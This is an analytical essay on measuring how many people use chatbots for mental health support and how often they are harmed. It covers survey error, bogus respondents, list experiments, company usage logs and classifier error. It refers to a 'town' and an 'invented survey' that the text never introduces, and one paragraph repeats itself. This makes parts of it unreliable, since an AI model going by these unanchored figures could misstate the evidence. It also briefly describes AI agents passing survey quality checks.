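In late November 2026, *JAMA Network Open* published a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 by Jon-Patrick Allem of Rutgers University, Alex Russell of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. Of those surveyed, 34.1% had ever used a chatbot for mental health support (Wong, 2026, *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*), and 27% had done so in the past month (Neuroscience News, 2026, *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health*).

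Neuroscience News calls this "a new national survey", but neither article says whether the sample was random or opt-in. A random sample would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. For an opt-in online panel, that margin would leave out the largest source of error, and it would be unwise to apply the 34% to all young Americans.

Probability-based surveys have found somewhat lower figures for similar ages. RAND found 22.2% and later 24.1% for ages 18 to 21, and KFF found 28% over the past year for ages 18 to 29. The earlier RAND figure comes from a very small group, but the later one comes from about 330 people, so chance is unlikely to explain its whole ten-point gap with the Rutgers figure. Rutgers also included people aged 22 to 24 and asked about "support", while RAND asked about advice in response to particular feelings. Use may also have grown between the surveys. A true figure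 of 34% is therefore plausible.

The Rutgers figure for the past month is harder to reconcile with RAND's. In the Rutgers survey, about four in five of those who had ever used a chatbot for support had done so in the past month (27 ÷ 34). In RAND's later survey, only 43% of users aged 12 to 21 sought advice at least monthly. If that proportion also held at ages 18 to 21, about 10% of people that age would be monthly users, compared with 27% in the Rutgers survey.

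Some occasional users will have happened to use a chatbot in the month before the survey, and many others may have started recently. But a sample with too many frequent chatbot users would produce the same pattern. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by asking respondents how often they use chatbots for any purpose and comparing the answers with those from a probability survey of the same age group.

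The survey also found that people who had used a chatbot for support in the past month were more likely to have marked symptoms of depression and anxiety. Sampling often affects associations like this less than it affects percentages, but it can still distort them. For example, if people with depression who use chatbots were especially keen to take part, the sample would exaggerate the link.

### People outside nearly every sample

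Almost all these surveys miss people who are in hospital, in acute crisis or without internet access. Online panels can't reach people who are offline unless the pollster supplies a device, as Ipsos did, or telephones them, as KFF did for part of its poll. A patient on a psychiatric ward may have no phone, and someone having a manic or psychotic episode is unlikely to complete a questionnaire.

Leaving out people without internet access makes estimates of use slightly too high. If 5% of adults are offline and none of them uses chatbots, a rate of 16% among online adults is equivalent to 15.2% among all adults.

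Leaving out people in crisis probably lowers a survey's estimate of how many adults use chatbots for mental health support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. But if 0.5% of all adults were too ill to answer a survey, and half of them used a chatbot for support, compared with 15% of everyone else, including them would raise the overall figure by less than 0.2 points.

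The same people matter far more to any estimate of harm. In the town, ten residents had psychosis that worsened while they were using a chatbot. A random survey of 1,000 of the 10,000 residents would select one of them on average. If that person was in hospital when the letter arrived, the survey would find no cases, but its estimate of how many residents use chatbots for support would barely change.

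## Whether survey answers about rare harms can be trusted

In autumn 2025, Censuswide polled 2,000 UK adults about chatbots and mental health for Mental Health UK. Of the 37% who had used a chatbot for support, 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions. That is about 81 of 740 users, or 4.1% of everyone polled. Taken at face value, this means chatbots have triggered or worsened psychotic symptoms in about one in 25 UK adults.

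Far fewer people than that have a psychotic illness of any kind. In *Psychotic Disorder*, a chapter of England's official survey of adult mental health, Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues estimated that 0.4% of adults had a psychotic disorder in the year before their 2023/4 interview. Combining that survey with those of 2007 and 2014 gave 0.5%. If all of these people had used a chatbot and become worse, they would account for only about an eighth of the harm reported in the poll.

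The comparison isn't exact, because symptoms are more common than disorders. In the official survey, 10% of participants met at least one screening criterion for psychosis, such as hearing voices, taking antipsychotic medication or having once been a psychiatric inpatient. Most of them did not have a psychotic disorder. Mental Health UK's figure is therefore not impossible, but it would mean that chatbots had caused or worsened a large share of the country's psychotic symptoms within three years of ChatGPT's release.

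### Possible explanations for the 11%

Some of the reports are probably true, and some of these may come from people whose symptoms were too mild for them to see a psychiatrist. Other respondents may have interpreted the terms loosely. For example, someone who developed an inflated view of a business idea after talking to a chatbot might call that a delusion, though a clinician would not.

Giving respondents a list of answers could also have raised the figure. People tick things on a list that they would not have mentioned unprompted, and careless respondents favour answers near the top. The charity's announcement gives neither the wording of the question nor the order of the answers.

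Finally, some respondents may have been bogus, meaning people who answer carelessly or falsely, or programs posing as people. The poll's figures for other harms give reason to suspect this. Among users, 11% said a chatbot had given them harmful information about suicide, 11% said it had made them more anxious or depressed, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Anxiety and depression are much more common than psychosis, so if chatbots made people worse, many more users should have reported them than reported psychosis. A group of respondents ticking every box would produce nearly equal figures. Censuswide could check this by counting how many of the 81 also reported the other three harms.

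The poll's question about harm went only to respondents who said they had used a chatbot for support, and anyone who says yes to everything will pass that filter. If only 4% of the sample answered this way, they would make up 11% of the apparent users and could produce the entire psychosis figure.

### Why rare outcomes are so vulnerable

If a share *b* of respondents are bogus and each says yes with probability *q*, and a share *p* of the sincere respondents truly had the outcome, then

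reported rate = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *b* × *q*.

Suppose 10,000 people answer a survey question about an outcome that 0.5% of them have experienced, and 4% answer at random, saying yes half the time. Then 48 of the 9,600 sincere respondents say yes, as do 200 of the 400 who answer at random. The measured rate is about 2.5%, and about four in five of the yes answers are false.

The same 400 people would do little damage to a question about something common, as the table shows.

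| True rate | Reported rate | Share of yes answers that are bogus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4% |
| 15% | 16.4% | 12% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |

A poll can therefore give a good estimate of how many people use chatbots for support but a useless estimate of how many of them develop psychosis, even with the same respondents. At the bottom of the table, the reported rate hardly depends on the true rate. If the true rate rose fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, the reported rate would rise by less than half a percentage point.

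A larger sample would not help, because the number of bogus answers would grow in proportion. Analysts could subtract them only if they knew *b* and *q* very accurately. If 2% of respondents were answering at random, a reported rate of 2.5% would imply a true rate of 1.5%. If 6% were, the implied rate would be below zero.

Random answers can also create false differences between groups. If 8% of under-30s and 2% of older respondents answered a yes-or-no question at random, about 4.5% of the younger group and 1.5% of the older group would report a harm that affected 0.5% of each. A newspaper could then wrongly report that young people faced three times the risk.

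### Whether Americans drank bleach

The CDC made roughly this mistake in 2020, when it looked into why calls to American poison centres about cleaning products had risen sharply at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* (Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) reported an opt-in online survey of 502 adults. Of these, 4% said that they or someone in their household had drunk or gargled diluted bleach in the past month to prevent infection. The figures for soapy water and for other cleaning or disinfectant products were also 4% each, and the three groups could overlap.

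Four per cent of 502 is about 20 people. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population and warned that an opt-in panel might not be representative. They also warned that the survey might underestimate risky behaviour because respondents might be embarrassed to admit it. They did not discuss whether people might have reported things they never did.

Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey twice that summer with the same questions and the same supplier of respondents, and again got 4% for each of the three, but they also added questions to check whether the answers were reliable. In the first sample of 600 people, 5.8% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, 11.9% said they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", an invented word, and 12.2% said they could name from memory everyone who had ever served in the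 US Senate. Respondents who made these claims also tended to report swallowing cleaning products.

In the second sample of 688 people, 473 passed the attention tests and the impossible question, and 12 of those still said they had swallowed a cleaning product. When the researchers asked whether they really had or had selected the answer by mistake, only three confirmed it, and two of those said it had been unintentional. The third reported being 20 years old, having four children and weighing 1,900 pounds, and typed "YXgyvuguhih" when asked to describe what had happened.

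Litman and colleagues' conclusion that problematic respondents made all the reports is a little too strong, because it rests on the second sample, where they classed anyone who failed to confirm a report as problematic. In the first sample, which had no follow-up questions, 1.3% of respondents who passed every check still reported swallowing a cleaning product. The lead author's company, CloudResearch, also sells software for screening respondents. But the follow-up questions make it very unlikely that anything near 4% of Americans drank bleach, and the researchers accept that a few people may have done so.

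Honest respondents also misunderstood questions. One person who reported gargling soapy water explained that their mother had once washed their mouth out for swearing. Others counted hand soap as a household cleaner. A question about whether a chatbot "worsened" delusions is at least as easy to misunderstand.

Bogus answers can create false associations as well as false cases. In CDC's survey, 39% of people who reported risky cleaning also reported health problems from cleaning products, compared with 16% of those who didn't. In the first repeat survey, risky cleaning explained 27.2% of the variation in reported symptoms among problematic respondents but 3.5% among the rest. Similarly, a respondent who falsely claims to confide in a chatbot every week and to have every symptom of depression would strengthen the apparent link between chatbot use and depression.

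### Submarine licences and space travel

The Pew Research Center has tested how many respondents to opt-in surveys will claim things that are almost certainly untrue. In a 2022 experiment, 12% of those under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic, though the true share rounds to zero. Pew published this result in 2024, after a poll by The Economist and YouGov had found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) called the poll's finding almost certainly wrong.

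*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a larger test that Pew ran in November 2024. Of 11,114 opt-in respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency abolished in 1920. Eight percent claimed to have served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

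Pew's questions flagged men more often than women, by nine percentage points, and flagged people who gave their age as 18 to 29 especially often. Bogus respondents may lie about their age and sex too, so this doesn't show that young men are dishonest. But the pattern may help explain why the Mental Health UK poll, unlike Pew's, found more use among men. Nobody has published a comparable test of Censuswide's respondents.

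Random sampling offers some protection, because people can't sign themselves up repeatedly to collect rewards. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in panels recruited at random. Even 1% is twice the rate of psychotic disorder in England, so a random sample is not enough to measure a harm this rare. Teenagers can also answer mischievously without being paid. In a large American study cited by Litman and colleagues, 253 adolescents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who met them in person could confirm only two.

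Organisations that commission polls may be unable to check for bogus respondents themselves. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a report citing a YouGov poll as evidence of a religious revival. Monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had apparently risen from 8% to 12% in six years, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. The charity withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* says the charity had spent three months investigating the data before publication but had no access to the systems YouGov used to detect ineligible respondents. The apparent rise of four percentage points was about the same size as the share of UK adults whose psychotic symptoms were supposedly caused or worsened by chatbots.

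### Answers written by AI

Respondents who get ChatGPT to answer for them may be harder to catch than those who claim to have visited the space station. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed the usual quality checks. The abstract of Westwood's 2025 paper, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), calls large language models a "potentially existential threat" to online surveys.

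Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood confuses three cases: a person asking a chatbot for help with an answer, a person giving an AI agent a survey link and letting it respond, and an agent joining a panel, building up a credible history and taking surveys without human involvement. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but they argue that staying in a panel undetected is much harder, because the better platforms track accounts, devices and behaviour over time. They also point out that Westwood withheld the agent's code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

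Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It identified 11% to 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk as suspected agents, and at most 1% of those from any other platform. Even these looked more like scripted bots than chatbots. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood said in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the detector.

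In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, the share who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. These shares are closer to upper limits on AI agents than to counts of them, because a person who pastes in text can also fail. One specially designed agent passed every test the researchers tried on it, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Fraudsters therefore have a good reason not to use it yet, though the price of running AI models tends to fall.

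A separate problem is that some respondents consult a chatbot while answering. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured this on Prolific by surveying 2,500 participants. They also obtained ChatGPT histories and records of completed studies from 408 others, and looked for exchanges in which ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer during a study.

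| Who or what the researchers examined | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 504 workers, asked directly | Had ever used AI to help with a study | 11.3% |
| 1,996 workers, asked through a list experiment | The same | 14.2% |
| 408 weekly ChatGPT users, observed | Had ever used ChatGPT for part of an answer | 68.4% |
| 712,930 submissions by those 408 | Included such help | 1.0% |

Of the 408 people, 68.4% used ChatGPT at least once, but only 1.0% of the group's submissions were assisted by it. Each person made about 1,750 submissions on average over up to three years, so they had many chances to use it at least once. Most used it rarely. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. Asking whether people have ever done something therefore gives a poor idea of how often they do it.

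The gap between 11.3% and 68.4% is harder to explain. Part of it comes from the samples, because all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly when they joined the research, compared with about 63% of the surveyed workers. But if 68.4% of those weekly users had used AI on a study, and nobody else had, the figure for all surveyed workers would still be about 43%, well above 11.3%. Some surveyed workers may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT two years earlier, or not thought of it as help. The 68.4% figure may also be too high, since the software that classified the exchanges made some mistakes, and one mistake is enough to count a worker as having "ever" used AI.

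For a question about harm, the share of submissions matters most. About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, rating or other fixed type of answer, so ChatGPT helped with such answers in roughly 0.5% of all submissions. If all of these had falsely reported a harm, they would have added half a percentage point to the reported rate, a quarter of what the random respondents added in the invented survey. Human carelessness is probably still the bigger problem, as Gordon's team also concluded. But Prolific is among the better platforms, so the share may be higher elsewhere. Sehgal and colleagues saw no increase up to February 2026, when the records ended, but later and more capable models could change that.

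### Concealment and list experiments

People may also hide things that did happen. Those who have kept their chatbot use from family and friends may be no more willing to tell a pollster. Someone whose chatbot use ended in a suicide attempt has an even stronger reason to keep quiet.

A list experiment lets people report something without admitting to it individually. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one of them a few harmless statements, asking only how many are true. The other group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. Since chance alone determined who saw which list, the groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so

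estimated rate = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it.

If the averages were 1.34 and 1.20, the estimate would be 14%, and nobody could tell which respondents it included.

Sehgal and colleagues used a double list experiment. Each respondent saw two lists of harmless statements about Prolific studies, for instance whether the latest one had asked about politics. The researchers added "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" to one list, chosen at random, and averaged the estimates from the two lists. They mixed common and uncommon statements so that few people would find every statement true, since reporting the maximum reveals the sensitive answer, and only about 1% of respondents reported it.

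The 14.2% result was close to the 11.3% from direct questions, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So there was little sign that workers were hiding their use of AI, although the method can't detect what people have forgotten.

List experiments are imprecise because the harmless statements add random variation. With almost 2,000 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%. That margin of 4.5 points would be tolerable for a question about using chatbots for support, which perhaps 16% of American adults do, but useless for a harm that affects 0.5%. Narrowing it to half a point would take about 160,000 respondents.

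The method doesn't correct for bogus answers either. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, so each adds half a case to the estimate, as they would by answering a direct yes-or-no question at random. If 4% of respondents did this, the estimate would again be two percentage points too high.

Psychosis is also hard to measure by survey because many people who have it don't believe they do. Brown and colleagues found that only 37% of people they identified as having a psychotic disorder in the past year thought they had ever had one. If sincere respondents in the invented survey recognised their illness at that rate, only 18 of the 48 true cases would say yes, along with the 200 false positives. The survey would miss most of the true cases, yet its total would still be more than four times the true number.

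### Checking the answers

Pollsters can do a lot to reduce false reports. The simplest precaution is a trap question that fits the subject. A survey about chatbots could include an invented one in its list of products, as Pew did with Fizzypress. In Pew's test, removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions from 7% to 1%. Commercial screening software cut it to 2%, but would have rejected nearly half the sample.

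The share of these yes-sayers rose to 12% when Pew kept only respondents whose names and addresses matched a voter database. Many honest people had declined to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly someone else's. Surveys that verify identities may still be better for other reasons, but a match is only weak evidence that a respondent is answering truthfully.

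Deleting everyone who fails a trap question could remove some of the people a survey on psychosis is meant to find. A person with grandiose delusions, for example, might sincerely claim to have visited the space station. It would be safer to mark respondents who make such claims for a closer look and publish the results with and without them.

A pollster could also ask a random half of the sample the same question about something unlikely to cause psychosis, such as a weather app. If 9% of weather app users said the app had triggered or worsened hallucinations or delusions, most of the 11% reported for chatbots would not be evidence of harm.

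Asking for details helps separate true reports from careless ones. A survey could ask people who report harm which chatbot they were using, when it happened, what they saw or believed, and whether anyone else noticed. In the cleaning survey, people who had sprayed themselves with alcohol described it clearly, and nobody gave a convincing account of drinking bleach. Written details are becoming less useful, though, because respondents can now use a chatbot to make up a plausible episode in seconds. Pew classed about 1% of its written answers as probably AI-generated and warned that it may have missed subtler ones.

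Interviews are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, and they can greatly change an estimate, as England's mental health survey shows. In 2023/4, 678 participants met at least one screening criterion for psychosis. Clinically trained interviewers examined 276 of them, and the survey confirmed 16 cases. Counting everyone who met a screening criterion would have given a psychosis rate of 10% instead of 0.4%.

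Mental Health UK would have needed to contact only about 81 people to check their answers. If interviewers had confirmed eight of the accounts, the rate would have been 0.4% of adults, a tenth of the original figure but still more than 200,000 people across the UK. Some of the 81 would have refused, as a quarter of those who screened positive in England did when asked about further contact. Refusals could come from bogus respondents with nothing to describe or from people too ill or frightened to talk, so the charity would have had to report them separately instead of counting them as false.

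## What company logs and donated conversations show

Usage logs include conversations that survey respondents have forgotten or would not admit to. But companies rarely publish how many people use their chatbots for support. They mostly publish the share of messages or conversations that involve support, which can be far smaller than the share of people who use chatbots for it.

### Shares of messages, conversations and users

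Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, who send 25,000 messages in 5,000 conversations in one week. Eighty users discuss their distress, each in a single conversation of six messages. They are 8% of users, but these conversations make up 1.6% of all conversations and contain 1.9% of all messages.

The most quoted log figure is the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that concerned relationships and personal reflection. It comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to assign each message to one of 24 topics. The messages dated from May 2024 to July 2025. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of them, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the study, by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard, as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations.

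The units are easy to confuse. The study's abstract describes the combined share of its three largest topics as a share of conversations, and Bernaerts and colleagues describe the 1.9% the same way.

### From messages to people

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and Silicon Canals gives their weekly total as about 18 billion messages, or 26 per user. At 1.9%, about 342 million messages a week concerned relationships and personal reflection. The number of people who sent them depends on how many each person sent:

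share of users = share of messages × messages per user ÷ relevant messages per person who sends any.

| Relevant messages per person per week | People | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 million | 49% |
| 5 | 68 million | 10% |
| 50 | 7 million | 1% |

The same 1.9% is therefore compatible with one user in a hundred or one in ten. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier OpenAI study, used classifiers to check, among other things, whether a user was actively seeking emotional support or comfort. It found a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use, which suggests the share is closer to one in a hundred.

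OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives a rough idea of the missing number, because its figures cover both users and messages. It estimates how many people show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The last column of the table combines these estimates with July's average of 26 messages per user.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Flagged messages per flagged user |
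|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 4 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

These averages are imprecise. The 0.01% could have been rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the first average could be anywhere from two to nearly six. The average of nine is probably too high, because the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, while the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. But if people who discuss relationships and feelings also send four to nine relevant messages a week, they make up about 5% to 12% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

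Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite an estimate that 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. This could be consistent with the 1.9% figure, which is a share of messages rather than people. If 8% of ChatGPT's users sent six such messages each, they would account for all 342 million. Because the UK figure is a share of all adults, the number needed could be lower. If half of UK adults used a chatbot in a given week, 8% of adults would be 16% of users, and three messages each would be enough. The two figures cover different populations and categories, so this shows only that both could be right.

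A weekly log will also count far fewer people than a survey that asks whether they have ever used a chatbot for support. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 181 applied psychology students in Belgium, and 40.4% had done so. Of those users, 9.6% did it weekly, 21.9% monthly and 68.5% rarely, and none did it daily. If "monthly" means one week in four and "rarely" means once in six months, about 18% of the users, or 7% of all the students, would appear in the logs for a given week. That figure may not apply to other groups, but much of the gap between surveys and logs may come from people who try a chatbot for support and seldom return.

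### Whether the logs refute the forum ranking

Deming has argued that ChatGPT's data contradict the *Harvard Business Review* ranking of generative AI uses, which was based on online posts and put therapy and companionship first. Deming points out that the corresponding topic makes up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

Deming is clearly right about the volume of messages. People sent about 15 times as many messages about writing as about therapy and companionship, and no plausible error in classifying them would reverse that order. Counting people instead of messages is unlikely to reverse it either. Writing accounts for 28.1% of messages, or about 5 billion a week. If people who used ChatGPT for writing sent an average of as many as 20 such messages a week, there would be about 250 million of them. Therapy and companionship could involve more people only if those users averaged fewer than 1.4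 messages a week.

However, the topic is narrower than mental health support. A question about the symptoms of depression could fall under health and self-care, which the study counts as practical guidance, and a request for help with a painful message to a parent could count as writing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied OpenAI's topics to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan in a separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They found that practical guidance grouped questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice.

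One of these researchers also read conversations that a classifier had labelled as expressing feelings or personal reflections, 100 from each country. Hardly any consisted only of emotional expression. People described their circumstances and then asked for something, such as an explanation of a new medicine or advice about a long-distance relationship. A system that gives each message one topic can record the feeling or the request but not both, so the share of messages with some emotional content is probably higher than 1.9%.

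The study also covers only ChatGPT, while the forum ranking covered generative AI in general. People who want a companion may choose a product designed for that. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Replika, a companion app, reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to Moore and colleagues. Even if all 40 million were active every week, which is unlikely, the order would not change.

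The logs therefore refute the claim that therapy is the most common use of generative AI, which BACP and PolitiFact both took from the ranking. They don't show that this use is rare, since 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 35 million people. They also don't measure how useful people find it, which was part of each use's score in the ranking.

### Anthropic's 2.9% and 6%

In 2025, Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, a category that included emotional support, advice and companionship. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put the share of people seeking personal guidance at about 6%. The second figure is about double the first, but the categories differ, so the two may not show a real increase.

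The categories are too different for this to show growth. Anthropic defined personal guidance as asking what one should do in one's own life, and excluded requests for objective information. Someone deciding whether to accept a job would count, but someone who described their grief without asking what to do might not. Of the guidance conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships, 11% personal finance and, according to Bernaerts and colleagues, 6% personal development. Health and wellness, relationships and personal development together made up about 2.7% of all the conversations studied, and many of the health questions were about physical health, such as doses of medicine.

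Anthropic drew a million conversations at random from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000, so a person who returned every night counted only once. But the result still doesn't measure the share of people who sought guidance at least once over those two months. If every user had 20 conversations and sought guidance in a random 6% of them, that share would be about 71% (1 − 0.94²⁰). If instead 6% of users sought guidance in all their conversations and the rest never did, it would be 6%. A sample with one conversation per user would give about 6% in both cases.

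### Classifier errors in rare emergencies

Applied to 700 million weekly users, OpenAI's October estimates would mean that about 490,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. A little over a million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about the same number would show heightened emotional attachment. The groups overlap, so adding the three figures would overstate the total.

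OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in how it measures something so rare can have a large effect. It says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of true cases, which is a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). OpenAI did not publish values for either.

Suppose that 0.07% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 true cases. It would also wrongly flag about 500 of the other 999,300 users, or one in 2,000. Its positive predictive value would be 630 out of 1,130, or about 56%, so nearly half the people it flagged would not have these signs.

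It would also report a rate of 0.113% instead of 0.07%. If the error rates are known, analysts can work backwards. For a true prevalence *p*,

share flagged = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives the **Rogan–Gladen correction**, named after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

*p* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

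With a flagged share of 0.113%, the formula gives the true share, 0.07%. It would also have corrected the town's count of chatbot users from 1,484, the number of people the health department's test flagged, to 1,200.

OpenAI's announcement does not make clear whether 0.07% is the share its system flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. If it is the share flagged, the true figure depends heavily on the system's error rates, which outsiders don't know.

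| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 0.07% are flagged | People, out of 700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.067% | 470,000 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.022% | 160,000 |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.12% | 840,000 |

A change of 0.06 percentage points in specificity is enough to reduce the estimated number of cases to zero. To measure specificity that precisely, reviewers would have to check tens of thousands of unflagged users and agree on what they were looking for. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were acceptable, but they were not judging whether the user was ill.

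The published figures give some reason to think the flags are not just random errors. OpenAI's detector flagged 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania. Users send an average of 26 messages a week, so if those flags were errors scattered at random, they would affect about 0.26% of users. OpenAI's figure was 0.07%, so the flagged messages are concentrated among fewer people. But false alarms can be concentrated too. For example, a novelist who spends a week writing a character with delusions might set off the detector many times.

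Classifier errors can also distort estimates of common behaviour. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the classifier labelled roughly a fifth of conversations in each country as expressive by the end of the period. When one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, the classifier's precision for this category was 35% and its recall 78%. Multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall reduces 20% to about 9%. This correction is uncertain because such a small sample can't have contained many expressive conversations. The researchers treat the raw share as an upper limit.

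The evidence that the expressive share rose is stronger than the evidence for its level. Among 449 people with long histories, it rose by 13.7 percentage points on average between their first three active months and their last three. The researchers compared each person with their earlier self, so a change in who was using ChatGPT can't explain the rise. They could not tell whether people had learned to share more or newer models had encouraged them to.

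### Who donates their conversations

In **data donation**, users give outside researchers copies of their own chat logs, so the researchers don't have to rely on company summaries. Researchers can also combine the conversations with survey answers, which company reports seldom do. But most people do not donate, and those who do may differ from the rest.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. The researchers offered $4 for the survey and another $20 for chat histories. Only 237 people (21%) donated their chats. Donors could choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive parts.

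The paper is inconsistent about how donors differed. The text describes them as more intensive users, but the regression table it cites shows the opposite, and the caption matches the table. After adjustment for other characteristics, each additional point on the intensity scale went with about 43% lower odds of donating. Donors might still have been heavier users before the adjustment, but the paper does not report that comparison. Its published results therefore suggest that the logs under-represent intensive users, who matter most for studying dependence. People more willing to confide in chatbots were more likely to donate, as were those with lower well-being.

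Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this bias with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results to match. Their model predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and length of use. It left out intensity, willingness to confide and well-being, although all three were associated with donating. The correction may therefore have removed only part of the bias.

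Other donation studies select people even more narrowly. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 932 people began a screening survey, 139 qualified as regular users of ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, and 52 finished. At the extreme, Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. If about half the messages came from the users, each user sent roughly 10,000 on average, which would take an average ChatGPT user nearly eight years. Such logs can show how a harmful conversation develops, but without a denominator they can't be used to calculate how often this happens.

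### What people report and what they typed

Logs also let researchers check what people say about their own use. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 participants to rank eight ways of using AI for personal questions, such as having it make a decision or set out the options. They then classified 140,834 of the participants' messages. Only 12 people had correctly named the way they used most often, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

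Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help in thinking a problem through and underestimate how often they asked for an answer. Asking AI to decide was the most common use in the logs but came third in participants' own accounts. Some of the mismatch may come from the classifier, which agreed with human annotators a little under three-quarters of the time, or from participants who understood the categories differently.

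This result concerns how people phrase requests, not what they talk about. Someone who can't rank eight styles of question may still remember whether they have ever told ChatGPT about a panic attack. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt survey questions about how often people use chatbots, or their main purpose in using them, than questions about whether something has ever happened.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates of how many Character.AI users sought companionship varied with the measure. When asked to pick one main purpose, 11.8% of users chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when describing their favourite chatbot in their own words. Among users who donated logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a classifier labelled as companionship.

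A person can use a service mainly for entertainment and still call a character a friend, so the results don't show that most users were hiding the truth. Small classifier errors could also have inflated the 92.9% figure. Donors shared an average of about 20 conversations each. If the classifier wrongly labelled 3% of conversations as companionship, 46% of people with 20 ordinary conversations would have at least one false match. Human annotators agreed with its labels 93% of the time, so a 3% error rate is possible.

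Role-play makes the labels even harder to interpret. In one example that the researchers labeled as emotional and social support, a user wants the strength to "carry on their legacy" in "an ongoing conflict". This sounds more like the plot of a fantasy story than a personal crisis.

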